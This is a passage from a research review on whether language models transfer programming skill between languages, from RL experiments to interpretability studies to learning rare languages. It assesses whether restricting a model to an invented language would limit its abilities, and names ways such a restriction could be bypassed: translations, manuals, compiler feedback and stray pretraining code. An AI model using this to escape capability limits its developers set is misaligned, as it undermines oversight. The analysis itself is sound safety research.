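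These results suggest that a developer could limit transfer by keeping parallel programs out of the training data. They also suggest that this limit would be fragile, because translated solutions to a few thousand problems were enough to improve transfer, and anyone with a language model that knows both languages can produce such translations.

### From Lua, Julia and R to Python

*Agnostics* measures transfer from low-resource languages to Python, the direction that matters for the imagined model. The researchers trained three copies of each of five small models on 5,369 Codeforces problems, one copy each for Lua, Julia and R. They then tested every copy in all three languages and in Python. The table shows the average change in the percentage of problems solved with one attempt.

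| Model | Language it trained in | Python | Other two low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | +9.7 | −1.1 | −3.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +13.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | +2.4 | +0.8 | +1.3 |
| Phi 4 Mini | +3.4 | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| SmolLM 3 3B | +5.1 | +0.8 | +0.3 |

Averaged over all five models, training added 6.8 points in the training language and about 0.5 points in Python. Python scores rose in 12 of the 15 cases, but usually by less than a point, which is small given that three runs of the same Lua training gave Lua scores about 3 points apart. These results, from other models and obscure source languages, agree with Wu, Wang and colleagues' finding that most of the gain stayed in the language of training.

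In these tests, training in one low-resource language did little or no harm to Python scores, but all 12 of the Qwen models' scores in the other low-resource languages fell. After training in Lua, for instance, Qwen 3 4B fell from 10% to 3% in R. *Agnostics* nevertheless presents the tests as showing that training in one language does not harm others.

Their analysis of the models' mistakes suggests a simpler explanation than missing translations. They had another language model classify the bugs in OCaml programs that Qwen 3 4B wrote before and after training in OCaml. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. The share with logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because the more basic errors had been hiding them. The other four languages followed the same pattern. Much of what the model learned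 was evidently how to write the training language correctly, which would be of little use in Python.

The imagined model, however, would already write its obscure language fluently, so reinforcement learning would have less syntax to fix and might teach it more about solving problems. In that respect, its training would resemble Llama's in Python more than Qwen's in OCaml. Llama's gains did not transfer well either, but Llama was weak at these problems in every language. No experiment here combines a strong model, an obscure language it knows well and a mainstream language it has never processed.

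Other evidence suggests that a change of presentation can limit transfer even when the underlying procedure stays the same. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that models trained on formal tasks with data structures, such as building a search tree, improved only modestly when the same tasks appeared inside realistic descriptions in ordinary language. The models had to work out which formal problem the description contained before they could use what they had learned.

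### Getting reinforcement learning started

If gains transfer poorly, someone who wanted a restricted model to write Python could train it in Python directly. Whether this works depends on how often the model succeeds at the start. *Agnostics* uses an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of G programs for each problem. Each program gets a reward R, here 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise, and the algorithm computes its advantage:

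advantage = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the programs in a group fail, or all pass, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) gives the probability of this as q^G + (1 − q)^G, where q is the probability that a program passes and G is the number of programs in the group.

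Before training, 0.09% of Qwen 3 4B's attempts at the Fortran problems were correct. At that rate, if all the problems were equally hard, about 97% of groups of 32 attempts would contain no correct solution, and the model would learn nothing from them. The remaining 3% were enough to raise its score on a separate set of Fortran problems from 0% to 15%. Over the whole of training, 6.6% of its attempts passed. During training, but not in the final test, the prompt included a paragraph of advice on common Fortran mistakes. The researchers set up the Fortran training in about an hour.

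Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026), in *Selective Left-Shift*, argue that reinforcement learning from scratch tends to stall because a model makes so many syntax errors that it rarely earns a reward. They therefore first taught Qwen3-8B the language they were testing, Ballerina, which is designed for cloud services and barely appears in pretraining data. The model wrote Ballerina programs and revised them using compiler errors and failed tests. They fine-tuned it on the programs that eventually passed, then applied reinforcement learning. The model's score on a set of standard problems rose by 45.3 points to 49.7%, without training on any human-written Ballerina programs.

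Both results concern transfer from mainstream languages to low-resource ones, and both models already knew how to program in Python. A model fluent in an invented language would also know how to program, so a similar method might teach it Python if it could already produce a few working Python programs. If it had no chance of producing one, reinforcement learning alone would have no successes to reinforce. A manual, a few examples or some fine-tuning could help it produce the first ones.

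Stray code in the pretraining data could do the same. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning carried reasoning skills to a new context only if pretraining had included some examples of that context. About 1% of the data was enough for robust transfer. The contexts were not programming languages, so the threshold may differ for code. But the result is another reason to doubt that a developer could make a language hard to learn just by making it rare in the training data.

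### Larger models and longer tasks

Experiments with coding agents, which edit files and run programs over many steps, suggest more transfer, though they rarely isolate the effect of language. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 of the company's tasks. This model has a trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as Llama-3.1-8B. It improved on all six outside benchmarks they tried. Its score rose from 31% to 43% on DeepSWE, where the tasks are to add features to software projects in five languages.

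The researchers read pairs of attempts from before and after training to see what had changed. The original model often came close on DeepSWE, where its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. In one case, it met almost all of the 20 requirements but put two functions in the wrong place. After training, the model was more likely to check every requirement, to test its program on cases it had not designed it around, and to avoid breaking existing features. Mehta and colleagues conclude that what transferred was "a way of finishing work" rather than knowledge of a subject.

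Habits like these should depend much less on the programming language than the rules of OCaml do, which could explain why agents seem to generalise better than models that write short contest programs. But Mehta and colleagues do not compare training languages, and they read only cases where the trained model newly succeeded. They would also have been less likely to find gains in language-specific knowledge on benchmarks where the model already knew most of what it needed.

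Two other papers report similar results. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in about 120,000 coding environments, which improved a model's ability to fix real bugs both in Python projects and on a benchmark covering nine other languages. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), agents fine-tuned to imitate records of work, mainly in Python, also did well on that multilingual benchmark. This second result concerns transfer from mainstream languages through fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

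*Scrouting* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that finds the files a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.63 in six languages outside its fine-tuning data, compared with 0.46 in three that it had trained on. The researchers warn that bugs in JavaScript and TypeScript, two of the training languages, may be harder to locate. They suggest that the model learned a general method of searching, but their attempt to improve it with 50 steps of reinforcement learning had no effect.

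## Whether models store a computation apart from its language

Reinforcement learning in one language mostly failed to improve a small model's programs in others, perhaps because the model represented each language separately. If a model stores a separate version of sorting for every language, sorting skill learned in an invented notation would be of little use in Python. A model that stores sorting once, independently of any language, would only need to learn how to write it in a new language. Researchers have looked inside models to see which description is more accurate.

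### Shared and separate parts

Some of the earliest evidence comes from models that turn programs into embeddings. Utpala, Gu and Chen (2023), in *Language Agnostic Code Embeddings*, treated each embedding e as a sum:

e = e_s + e_a

Here e_s depends on the programming language and e_a on what the program does. The simplest way to estimate e_s is to average the embeddings of many programs in one language. Averaging largely cancels the differences in what the programs do, leaving the language's contribution. Subtracting that average from a program's embedding gives an estimate of e_a.

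The researchers then used the embeddings to search for a program's translation in a database. The score is 100 if the correct translation always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. A model called CodeT5+ scored 89.5 when the database contained only programs in the target language. It scored 49.0 when they added programs in other languages, and 29.9 when those included the language of the original program. A larger database is harder to search, but the models also tended to rank programs in the original language above better matches in other languages. The best method of removing e_s raised the score of 29.9 to 41.7.

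Wu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models represent programming languages in a fragmented way, while Utpala and colleagues emphasise that the shared and language-specific parts can be separated. The results support both readings, since a shared part existed but the language-specific part often outweighed it. As few as 100 programs per language were enough to estimate e_s, and the programs did not have to be translations of each other. Removing e_s made little difference in models that had already trained on matching programs in several languages. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on parallel programs brings equivalent programs closer together inside a model. However, all five models in the 2023 study were small by current standards, and they were tested only on finding programs.

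Models that write code show a similar mixture. Each layer of a model contains many neurons, units that each compute one number. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found language-specific neurons in Llama 3.1 for most of the programming languages it tested, but not for Java or C#, which the model represented much like other languages. Neurons exclusive to one language were in the layers nearest the output. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) found some neurons that mattered for one language and others that mattered for all of them. The most language-independent representations were in the middle layers. We would expect this arrangement if a model first works out what to compute and then how to write it.

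Sharing also varies with the model and the construct. *What, Where, and How* (2026) compared neurons for seven pairs of equivalent constructs in Python and Rust, such as loops and imports. A DeepSeek model shared neurons for all seven pairs and a Qwen model for six, and the DeepSeek model's overall sharing was 1.94 times as high. Qwen's exception was function definition (`def` in Python, `fn` in Rust), where sharing was only 3.8%. The paper attributes this to how different the two forms look. If that is right, models might also share little between Python and an invented notation that looks different from it almost everywhere.

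### Changing the function and keeping the language

Shared neurons don't prove that a model uses a shared representation when it writes a program. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, 2026) tested this by editing what models had stored and checking whether the programs changed as expected.

Each prompt consisted of a description, such as a request for a Rust function that adds up the digits of a number, followed by a suffix with formatting instructions, which was the same in every prompt. As a transformer (the usual kind of language model) processes a prompt, it stores numbers for every token at every layer and uses them later through a mechanism called attention. The researchers use Z to refer to the numbers stored for the suffix.

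They then masked the description by blocking attention to the words that name the function or the language. The suffix mentions neither, so a model that still writes the right program must have stored that information in Z before the masking. Across 26 models, those better at programming tended to be more robust to masking.

The researchers' hypothesis is that Z is roughly a sum of separate contributions:

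Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s)

Here f is the function, λ is the language, and s is the strategy, such as a loop or recursion (a function that calls itself). Z_0 is the part common to all prompts. If the formula holds, adding Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum) to the stored state should turn a program that adds digits into one that multiplies them, in any language.

To estimate that difference for Rust, for example, the researchers average the states for "multiply the digits" prompts in the other nine languages, and subtract the average for "add the digits" prompts in the same nine. They then add the result to the Rust state. No Rust prompt contributes to the edit, so it can work only if the other languages represent the change in a similar way. They used such edits in three tests:

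- In transport, the prompt asks for one function and the edit replaces it with another.
- In installation, the prompt names a language but no function, and the edit supplies the function.
- In composition, the prompt names neither, and the researchers add one edit for the function and another for the language.

They also transported and installed languages and strategies. The ten languages were Python, JavaScript, C, C++, Ruby, Java, Go, Rust, OCaml and Haskell. Each program had to pass six tests.

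The edits largely worked in two of Google's Gemma 4 models and in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, even when the prompt named neither the function nor the language. This is better evidence than overlapping neurons, because the edits changed what the models wrote. The four functions were very similar, though. Each goes through the digits of a number and returns their sum, their product, the sum of their squares or the count of even digits. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether a model could represent, say, a web server independently of its language.

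A harder test used modifiers, changes that can apply to many functions. The researchers subtracted the state for "add the digits" from the state for "add the digits and square the result" to get an edit for squaring, then added that edit to the state for another function, such as the product of the digits. They estimated each edit from prompts that differed from the new prompt in function, language and wording. These edits worked in 30% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, while random edits never produced the intended program. So some changes carry over to new functions and languages, but much less reliably than the simple formula suggests.

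### One example, other languages

Christensen and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn a function from a program in one language and write it in another. They used four functions with made-up names:

- Vantril counts the distinct digits in a number, so the vantril of 1223 is 3.
- Thulep subtracts the smallest digit from the largest.
- Kanex adds one to every digit and sums the results.
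- Faromin does the same as kanex but uses each distinct digit only once.

The researchers showed a model one program, followed by a suffix that asked it to write the same function but didn't name a language. They copied the stored state for the suffix into a new prompt that had no example program, and only then named a different language. Ten languages give 90 ordered pairs of source and target for each function, or 360 for all four functions. The table adds up the results for the four functions and also includes the results for modifiers.

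| Model | Pairs that worked before copying | Share of those that worked after copying | Modifiers that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 78% | 93% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 72% | 95% | 44% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 49% | 98% | 55% |
| RWKV-7 13B | 85% | 100% | 69% |

For Gemma and Qwen, a pair counted as working before copying if the model wrote a correct program with the example masked. Masking does not apply to RWKV-7, which has no attention and carries everything forward in a fixed-size state. No model succeeded without an example, or when the researchers added random noise instead of a copied state.

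The 93 to 100% success rates count only the pairs that had already worked, and the researchers picked functions that did well under masking. Across all 360 pairs, the copied state led to a correct program in 73% of cases for the larger Gemma model and 48% for Qwen.

A model might pass this test by storing the text of the example and translating it afterwards. To check, the researchers asked for the function in the same language as the example. When the example was visible, the Gemma and Qwen models nearly always repeated it word for word. With only the copied state, they did so in one of 120 attempts, though 80 of the programs were correct. This is good evidence that those models had stored something more general than the text. RWKV-7, however, reproduced the example in 35 of 40 attempts. Its perfect score after copying is weaker evidence of an abstract representation because its state may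 contain the program itself.

When the researchers averaged the states from examples in different languages, the result usually still worked for vantril and thulep. For kanex, however, the average lost the unusual step of adding one to each digit, and the larger Gemma model wrote a plain sum of digits in all ten languages. States from single examples preserved that step in 42 of 50 cases. The clearest thing the languages shared was therefore a function that the model probably already knew well.

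### Teaching a new function in Python

The researchers then fine-tuned models on an invented function in Python alone and tested them in the other nine languages. For vantril, the training set had nine examples, combining three wordings of the request with three Python programs. Each run made 36 passes over these examples, and the researchers tried three learning rates.

The capable models learned to write vantril and the other three functions in several of the held-out languages. The control was a 6.9-billion-parameter version of Pythia, an older and much weaker model. It learned vantril in Python but did not write it in any other language, even those it could already program in.

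Wu and colleagues obtained what looks like the opposite result with reinforcement learning, but on quite different tasks. Counting distinct digits is easy, and a capable model can do it in all ten languages before any fine-tuning. It only has to learn that "vantril" means counting distinct digits, and can then use what it already knows about each language. Reinforcement learning on contest problems is meant to improve programming skill itself, which is harder to transfer. Wu and colleagues also used an older model.

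The vantril test therefore shows that a capable model can learn a new function in one language and use it in others it already knows. The training was in Python, so the transfer was from a mainstream language, in some cases to less common ones such as OCaml. A model trained only on an invented notation would first have to learn Python, but it would not also have to relearn each function if it represented functions independently of their notation.

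### Traces of the source language

Even the models where the tests worked best don't fully separate a computation from its language. In one case, Christensen and colleagues took Gemma's state for an iterative strategy from a Haskell prompt and added it to a Java prompt. Gemma usually writes an iterative Java function with a `while` loop, but after the edit it wrote valid Java with a helper function that called itself and passed along a running total. Haskell programmers often write loops this way, and the researchers call the result "Haskell flavored" Java.

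To account for such cases, they add a correction to the strategy's contribution:

Z_S ≈ Z_S(s) + δZ_S(s, λ)

The extra term depends on both the strategy and the source language. Averaging over several languages tends to remove it, but a single language can leave a visible trace. These traces were more common between very different languages, such as Haskell and Java. Most of the ten languages have similar loops, variables and functions, so a formalism without them might leave larger traces. But the Java program in this example was correct, and writing Python in an odd style would not limit a model much.

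The state at the suffix also does not appear in every model. The same edits largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, and the researchers argue that this model may store the information elsewhere, such as in the program it has written so far. Models with only pretraining also did much worse under masking than versions later trained to follow instructions. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers had to prompt the pretrained models. Still, later training, which often includes more code, may contribute a lot to a clean separation at this point in the prompt.

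Changing the wording also reduced the success rate, but most edits still worked on new prompts with phrasings that had not been used to make them.

### Eight artificial languages

A model might separate functions from languages because this saves space. If storing what a function does takes 10 dimensions (independent numbers) and storing the details of each language takes 5, keeping a separate copy of the function for each of 20 languages would take 20 × (10 + 5) = 300 dimensions. Storing the function once and sharing it across languages would take 10 + 20 × 5 = 110. With K languages, sharing saves K − 1 copies of the function.

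To see whether training would produce this arrangement, Christensen and colleagues generated synthetic data using three "functions" and eight "languages". A function is a rule for producing sequences of the symbols 0, 1 and 2. One rule rarely repeats a symbol. Another produces groups of three in which the last symbol is usually the sum of the first two, modulo 3. The third drifts between phases that each favour a different symbol. The language determines which tokens stand for the symbols. They trained small transformers only to predict the next token, without labels for the function or language of each sequence.

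The researchers trained two kinds of model. In the windowed model, each layer could attend only to the current token and the seven before it, so information from further back had to pass through intermediate tokens. The dense model could attend to the entire sequence. Both learned to predict the sequences almost perfectly.

Each test prompt had 36 tokens that could indicate the function and language, followed by a suffix of four blank tokens. The researchers masked the first 36 tokens and edited what the model had stored for the blanks. On the composition test, which supplied both the function and the language, the windowed model scored 0.99 out of 1 and the dense model scored 0.09. Guessing would score about 0.03.

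The dense model may have had a shared representation despite its failure. Given a prompt with the correct function and language, it scored only 0.08 once the researchers masked the prompt. It had evidently stored little about the task at the blanks, since it could look back at the original tokens whenever it needed them. The windowed model could not, so it had to carry the information forward. Two models can therefore predict equally well but store information in different places, so a failure at one position is weak evidence that a model lacks a shared representation.

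The experiment shows that training on token prediction alone can produce a shared representation, but its languages were much more alike than Python and an invented notation would be. About four-fifths of the tokens that carried symbols came from a set common to all eight languages, and the rest were specific to one language. A model could learn the functions largely from the common tokens. The earlier English and Arabic models, which had no common tokens, did not share knowledge between the languages. Useful follow-ups would be to repeat the toy experiment without common tokens or to add a ninth language after training.

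### Models trained on a single language

All the language models in these tests had trained on many programming languages, so the results do not show that a model trained on only one would separate what a program does from how it is written. The space-saving argument gives a reason to doubt that it would, because with one language K − 1 is zero and the model saves no space by storing functions separately.

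English might serve as the missing second language, since the imagined model could save space by representing a loop once for both English explanations and code. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* hints at this. It found both English words and programming keywords in Llama's intermediate layers before the expected output emerged. But Llama had trained on many languages besides English, so the finding doesn't show what would happen in a model trained only on English and one invented notation.

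A model can at least learn what programs do from a single small language. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024) trained a 350-million-parameter model from scratch on Karel, a teaching language for moving a robot around a grid. The programs used only five commands, with no loops or conditions. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained five starting grids, the five resulting grids and a program that produced them. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

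Jin and Rinard trained a small network to predict the robot's position, direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's internal activity as it wrote each command. The network was about 79% accurate, even though the model's training examples never showed the robot's position partway through a program. The small network might have worked out the answers itself from a record of the commands in that activity, so the researchers also trained networks to predict, from the same activity, what the answers would be if the commands had different meanings. Those networks were less accurate, which suggests that the model itself represented what the commands did.

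This is encouraging for transfer, because a model that represents what its programs do has learned something that could be useful in another language. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the model represented those effects independently of Karel's commands, because it had no other language to express them in.

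## Languages that are new or rarely used

A model that already programs well can learn a new language from very little code. But it usually needs training or a chance to run its programs, and documentation alone helps much less. The evidence comes from several real languages with little public code and one invented language. All the models had already trained on mainstream languages, so the results concern transfer from mainstream languages to obscure ones.

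### Gleam and MoonBit

Gleam is a functional language for programs that do many things at once, and MoonBit is a general-purpose language for cloud computing. Gleam's first stable version came out in March 2024, and MoonBit's compiler became available that December. In July 2025, the code-sharing site GitHub had about 2,900 projects in Gleam and 400 in MoonBit, compared with 21.5 million in Python. In *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026) translated three sets of programming problems into both languages and gave them to GPT-4o, o3-mini and two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models.

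With no help, the models solved an average of 79% of the problems in Python and Java, 62% in five less common languages such as Lua and Haskell, and 9% in two new languages, Gleam and MoonBit. On the hardest set of 227 problems, no model solved much more than 1% in either new language. The 9% probably overstates the models' ability in these languages. One of the easier problems is to compute the volume of a cube, and the prompt includes the first line of the function in the new language. The model only has to add `return l * l * l;`, which is also valid Java.

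Syntax errors made up about two-thirds of GPT-4o's failures in the new languages and as many as 90% of o3-mini's in Gleam, but typically less than 10% in the better-known languages. The low scores are weak evidence about whether the models could work out a solution, because most of the failed programs never ran.

The researchers then compared several ways of teaching the languages. The table shows the percentage of the hardest problems that Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B solved in one attempt.

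| Method | Gleam | MoonBit |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Five similar examples in the prompt | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| Retrieved documentation | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Manual written for these problems | 1.8 | 6.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.0 | 10.9 |
| Further pretraining | 12.5 | 25.9 |
| Further pretraining plus instruction-following | 26.1 | 32.6 |

To make the manual, the researchers found every part of the documentation that the test problems needed and had GPT-4.1 condense it into explanations and examples. Its results therefore give a rough upper limit on how much documentation in a prompt can help. On the easier HumanEval problems in MoonBit, the model scored 32% with the manual, close to the fine-tuned model's 35%. On the hard problems, the manual helped no more than ordinary retrieval in MoonBit and only slightly more in Gleam.

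Further pretraining on Gleam or MoonBit files and documentation worked better than fine-tuning, partly because it could use more of the available text. Fine-tuning needed functions paired with descriptions, which left 3.6 million tokens for Gleam and 0.5 million for MoonBit. Further pretraining used 28.3 million tokens for Gleam and 13.7 million for MoonBit.

The last method deals with a side effect. Developers often release a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and an instruct model, which they have trained further to follow instructions. More pretraining can damage an instruct model's ability to follow them, so the researchers trained the base model and then added the difference between the two released versions:

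final weights = base weights after Gleam training + (instruct weights − base weights)

This step uses no Gleam code, yet it raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, on the HumanEval problems in Gleam from 19% to 52%. The model must have learned more Gleam than its first score reflected, although part of the gain may have come from the longer reasoning that the added weights allowed. A test given straight after retraining could similarly understate a restricted model's progress.

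With this method, the 32-billion-parameter model did about as well on the hard problems in MoonBit as its original instruct version did in Haskell (31.6%) and Racket (33.0%), but far worse than that version did in Python (70.6%). However, 13.7 million tokens is very little by pretraining standards. Yang and colleagues used 64 billion tokens of each language, more than 4,000 times as many, in their experiments on mixing languages.

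Further pretraining also made Qwen 3 8B as good at MoonBit as a fine-tuned model four times its size. The smaller model scored 37%, 42% and 20% on the three sets, and the larger one scored 35%, 42% and 13%. But in Gleam, the larger model was ahead by 5 and 14 points on the two easier sets, and the models had similar scores on the hardest. The amount of data could explain the difference. For MoonBit, further pretraining used 27 times as many tokens as fine-tuning, but for Gleam it used only 8 times as many. So the MoonBit result does not show that an 8-billion-parameter model learns a language as well as a 32-billion-parameter one from the same material.

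### Examples, descriptions and disguised keywords

Giagnorio and colleagues found that examples in the prompt reduced syntax errors by 15%, compared with 9% for retrieved documentation. An older paper, *Evaluating In-Context Learning of Libraries for Code Generation* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2023), found a much larger advantage for examples and also tested how much models depend on familiar words. Its experiment used Isabelle, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

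The models had to prove 140 statements in algebra. For each one, the prompt contained the statement in Isabelle and an informal proof in English. To teach the language, it also included either eight worked examples or descriptions of the 12 keywords the problems required. Because the models might have trained on Isabelle, the researchers repeated the test with every keyword replaced by a random string. The table shows the percentage of statements proved.

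| Help in the prompt | GPT-4, real keywords | GPT-4, disguised | GPT-3.5, real keywords | GPT-3.5, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight examples | 39.3 | 31.4 | 30.0 | 9.3 |
| Keyword descriptions | 15.0 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 0.0 |

When given examples, GPT-4 kept four-fifths of its score after the keywords were changed, while GPT-3.5 kept less than a third, so GPT-3.5 evidently depended much more on recognising the words. Models scored about the same whether the keywords were replaced with synonyms, which preserved their meaning, or with random strings. Models given only descriptions improved when the prompt also included a few disguised proofs, even without the statements being proved.

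GPT-4 could therefore use Isabelle's structure without its vocabulary, but it may not have learned that structure from the prompt. The disguise changed only the keywords, not the mathematical notation or the order of the steps, so a model that already knew Isabelle could work out which string stood for which keyword. For the same reason, renaming Python's keywords alone would probably not limit a model much. The experiment did not test invented languages that also change how programs are put together.

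### Reading the manual and running the code

Models improve far more when they can run their programs and correct the errors. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a functional language with unusually strict types. An Idris type can include a fact such as the length of a list, and the compiler rejects programs that might violate it.

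| Help given to GPT-5 | Exercises solved, out of 56 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Failed tests, for one or five rounds | 27 |
| A guide to its own common mistakes | 30 |
| The Idris reference manual | 34 |
| Compiler errors and failed tests, for up to 20 rounds | 54 |

On the hard exercises, GPT-5 spent most of its rounds fixing compiler errors. Once a program compiled, it usually needed few further changes to pass the tests. GPT-5 could evidently work out how to solve most of the exercises and mainly had trouble writing the solutions in valid Idris.

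The last method also gave GPT-5 many more attempts than the others. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the gain, because GPT-5 solved no more exercises after five rounds of failed tests than after one. But they make the result hard to compare with GPT-5's score in Python, where it solved 45 of 50 exercises in a single attempt. *PROBE* (2026) also found that compiler feedback helped more consistently than an example in the prompt, though the average gain from feedback was only about 5 percentage points.

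Shen and colleagues built an agent for Cangjie that combines documentation with feedback from running code. It can browse the manual's table of contents, open a section, search by meaning and look up a type. It can also run any piece of code, or submit a complete program to a set of public tests. The agent has up to 15 turns and chooses each action based on the problem and everything it has done so far. Its final program counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

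This raised Qwen3-Max from 8% to 74% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 45% to 82% on the 155 HumanEval problems. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 0% to 64% and Qwen3-Max from 0% to 72% on translating Java programs into Cangjie. None of these gains involved training.

The researchers removed the tools one at a time to find out which mattered. Without the ability to run or submit code, Qwen3-Max solved 54% of the HumanEval problems, close to the 53% it solved with repeated documentation searches and no agent. Removing the search tool also cut its score to 54%. The agent thus needed both to look things up and to test its code. Some of its advantage over plain retrieval probably came from the public tests, which the retrieval methods could not use.

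The agent learned Cangjie only for the problem at hand. Its weights did not change, and it began the next problem with an empty history, so it might have to look up the same rule again. This is slower than knowing the language, but a restricted model with a manual and an interpreter could use the same method to do some work in Python without retraining.

Repairing programs was much easier than writing them. DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed 56% of faulty Cangjie programs without help but could write only 3% of the HumanEval programs. Each faulty program compiled and contained a single bug, so it served as an example of correct Cangjie syntax. A model that cannot write programs in a language from scratch may still be able to modify existing code in it.

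### Which parts of the skill carry over

Gleam, MoonBit and Cangjie may all have appeared in the models' training data. To avoid this problem, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a language called PyLang for *Syntax Without Semantics*. It has curly braces and semicolons like C and JavaScript, but no `for` loops, classes or standard library. Even turning the text "42" into a number, which in Python is `int(s)`, takes 10 to 15 lines.

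The researchers compared PyLang with Python on 352 test problems. They fine-tuned separate copies of Qwen 3 models for each language, using solutions to the same 2,250 problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | PyLang before | PyLang after | Python after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.0 | 36.1 | 47.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0 | 38.6 | 57.4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.4 | 47.2 | 63.6 |

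The models learned PyLang's syntax quickly. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of PyLang programs that failed to parse fell from 77% to 2.5%. But a gap of 12 to 19 points remained between PyLang and Python, and reinforcement learning did not close it. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's scores by 2.9 points in PyLang and 2.8 in Python.

The choice of algorithm also carried over, at least in stronger models. The researchers used a language model to judge whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions to the same problem in two languages used the same algorithm. The algorithms matched in 79% of cases for Python and PyLang, and in 80% for Python and Java. Sonnet solved 112 problems in Python that it failed in PyLang. In 84 of these, it chose the same algorithm in both languages but made a mistake implementing it in PyLang, such as misreading the input or using a feature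 that PyLang lacks.

The smaller, fine-tuned models were less consistent. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model used the same algorithm in both languages only 51% of the time, and the 8-billion-parameter one 38%. When both programs were correct, agreement rose to between 73% and 86%. The paper's claim that models have a "language-agnostic algorithmic understanding" therefore fits Sonnet better than Qwen.

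Sonnet's mistakes were also easier to prevent than the paper suggests. With the basic prompt, Sonnet had to work out PyLang's rules from the interpreter's Python source code, which the prompt included, and it solved 16.5% of the problems. Adding examples of common operations, such as splitting a line into words, raised this to 40.3%. Adding a short set of rules instead of the examples raised it to 37.4%. These rules banned comments and gave a substitute for expressions like `arr[i][j]`. With both the examples and the rules, Sonnet solved 58.0%, compared with 87.5% in Python.

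Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that examples of working code help far more than stated rules, but the rules helped Sonnet 4.5 almost as much as the examples did. The results for the older Sonnet 4 fit the conclusion better, because its score fell from 12.5% to 8.2% when it got only the rules.

The remaining gap could exist even if the models knew PyLang well, because PyLang is harder to write than Python. Its programs are three to five times as long as the Python versions, which leaves more room for mistakes. The fine-tuned models' gap was 36 to 39 points on problems that rely heavily on Python's built-in functions, and at most 17 points on problems that need few of them. The researchers regard the smaller gap as a purer measure of the models' difficulty with an unfamiliar language. But many of the problems that need few built-in functions still require a program to read numbers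 from text, which takes one short call in Python and many lines in PyLang. A better control would be to make the models write Python without `for` loops or built-in functions.

The imagined model would have less of this difficulty because it would be moving from an obscure language to a mainstream one. A programmer fluent in PyLang could write almost the same program in Python, with the same `while` loops and hand-written sorting. The result would be long and unidiomatic, but it could pass the tests. The model could therefore write working Python before learning Python's libraries, though it would need them to write good Python.

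### FORM and the type of task

How well a model does in an unfamiliar language also depends on what it has to write. FORM is a language for algebra on very long expressions, and particle physicists have used it since the 1980s. A FORM program typically declares some symbols, defines an expression, applies rules that replace one pattern with another, and prints the result. Chargeishvili tested models on FORM with and without documentation in *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026).

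Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of 100 open-ended instructions, and the four models tested on 44 tutorial exercises also scored zero. The largest models did much better on 32 more complex problems. On the 22 with a single correct answer, DeepSeek-V4 Flash solved nine, GLM-5.2 eight and GLM-5.3 seven.

Chargeishvili attributes the difference to the type of task. The more complex problems are self-contained and resemble general symbolic programming, so a model can use what it knows about algebra from other systems. The instructions and tutorial exercises depend more on FORM's own idioms. For example, knowing how to add up a series does not help a programmer guess what FORM does when a loop adds successive powers of x to an expression. After five steps, most languages give x + x² + x³ + x⁴ + x⁵, but FORM gives just x⁵ unless the programmer puts a `.sort` command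 between the steps, because each new definition replaces the previous one.

This explanation is plausible, but Chargeishvili did not test it by varying the idioms while keeping the problems the same. The results also cast doubt on the paper's description of FORM as almost absent from the models' training data. The larger models had probably trained on some FORM code, since a model trained on none could hardly write correct programs for nine of 22 problems without documentation.

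A 6,000-character syntax guide made a large difference. With it, 65% of GLM-5.3's programs for the 100 instructions ran without errors, and the small Qwen3-8B rose from 0% to 34%. But the best general model gave the expected answer on only 5.6% of the 89 instructions whose answers could be checked. This is a lower bound, because many of the instructions were vague. One asked for "simpler expressions" without giving the rules for simplifying. On 664 fully specified calculations, GLM-5.2 was correct 75.5% of the time with the guide.

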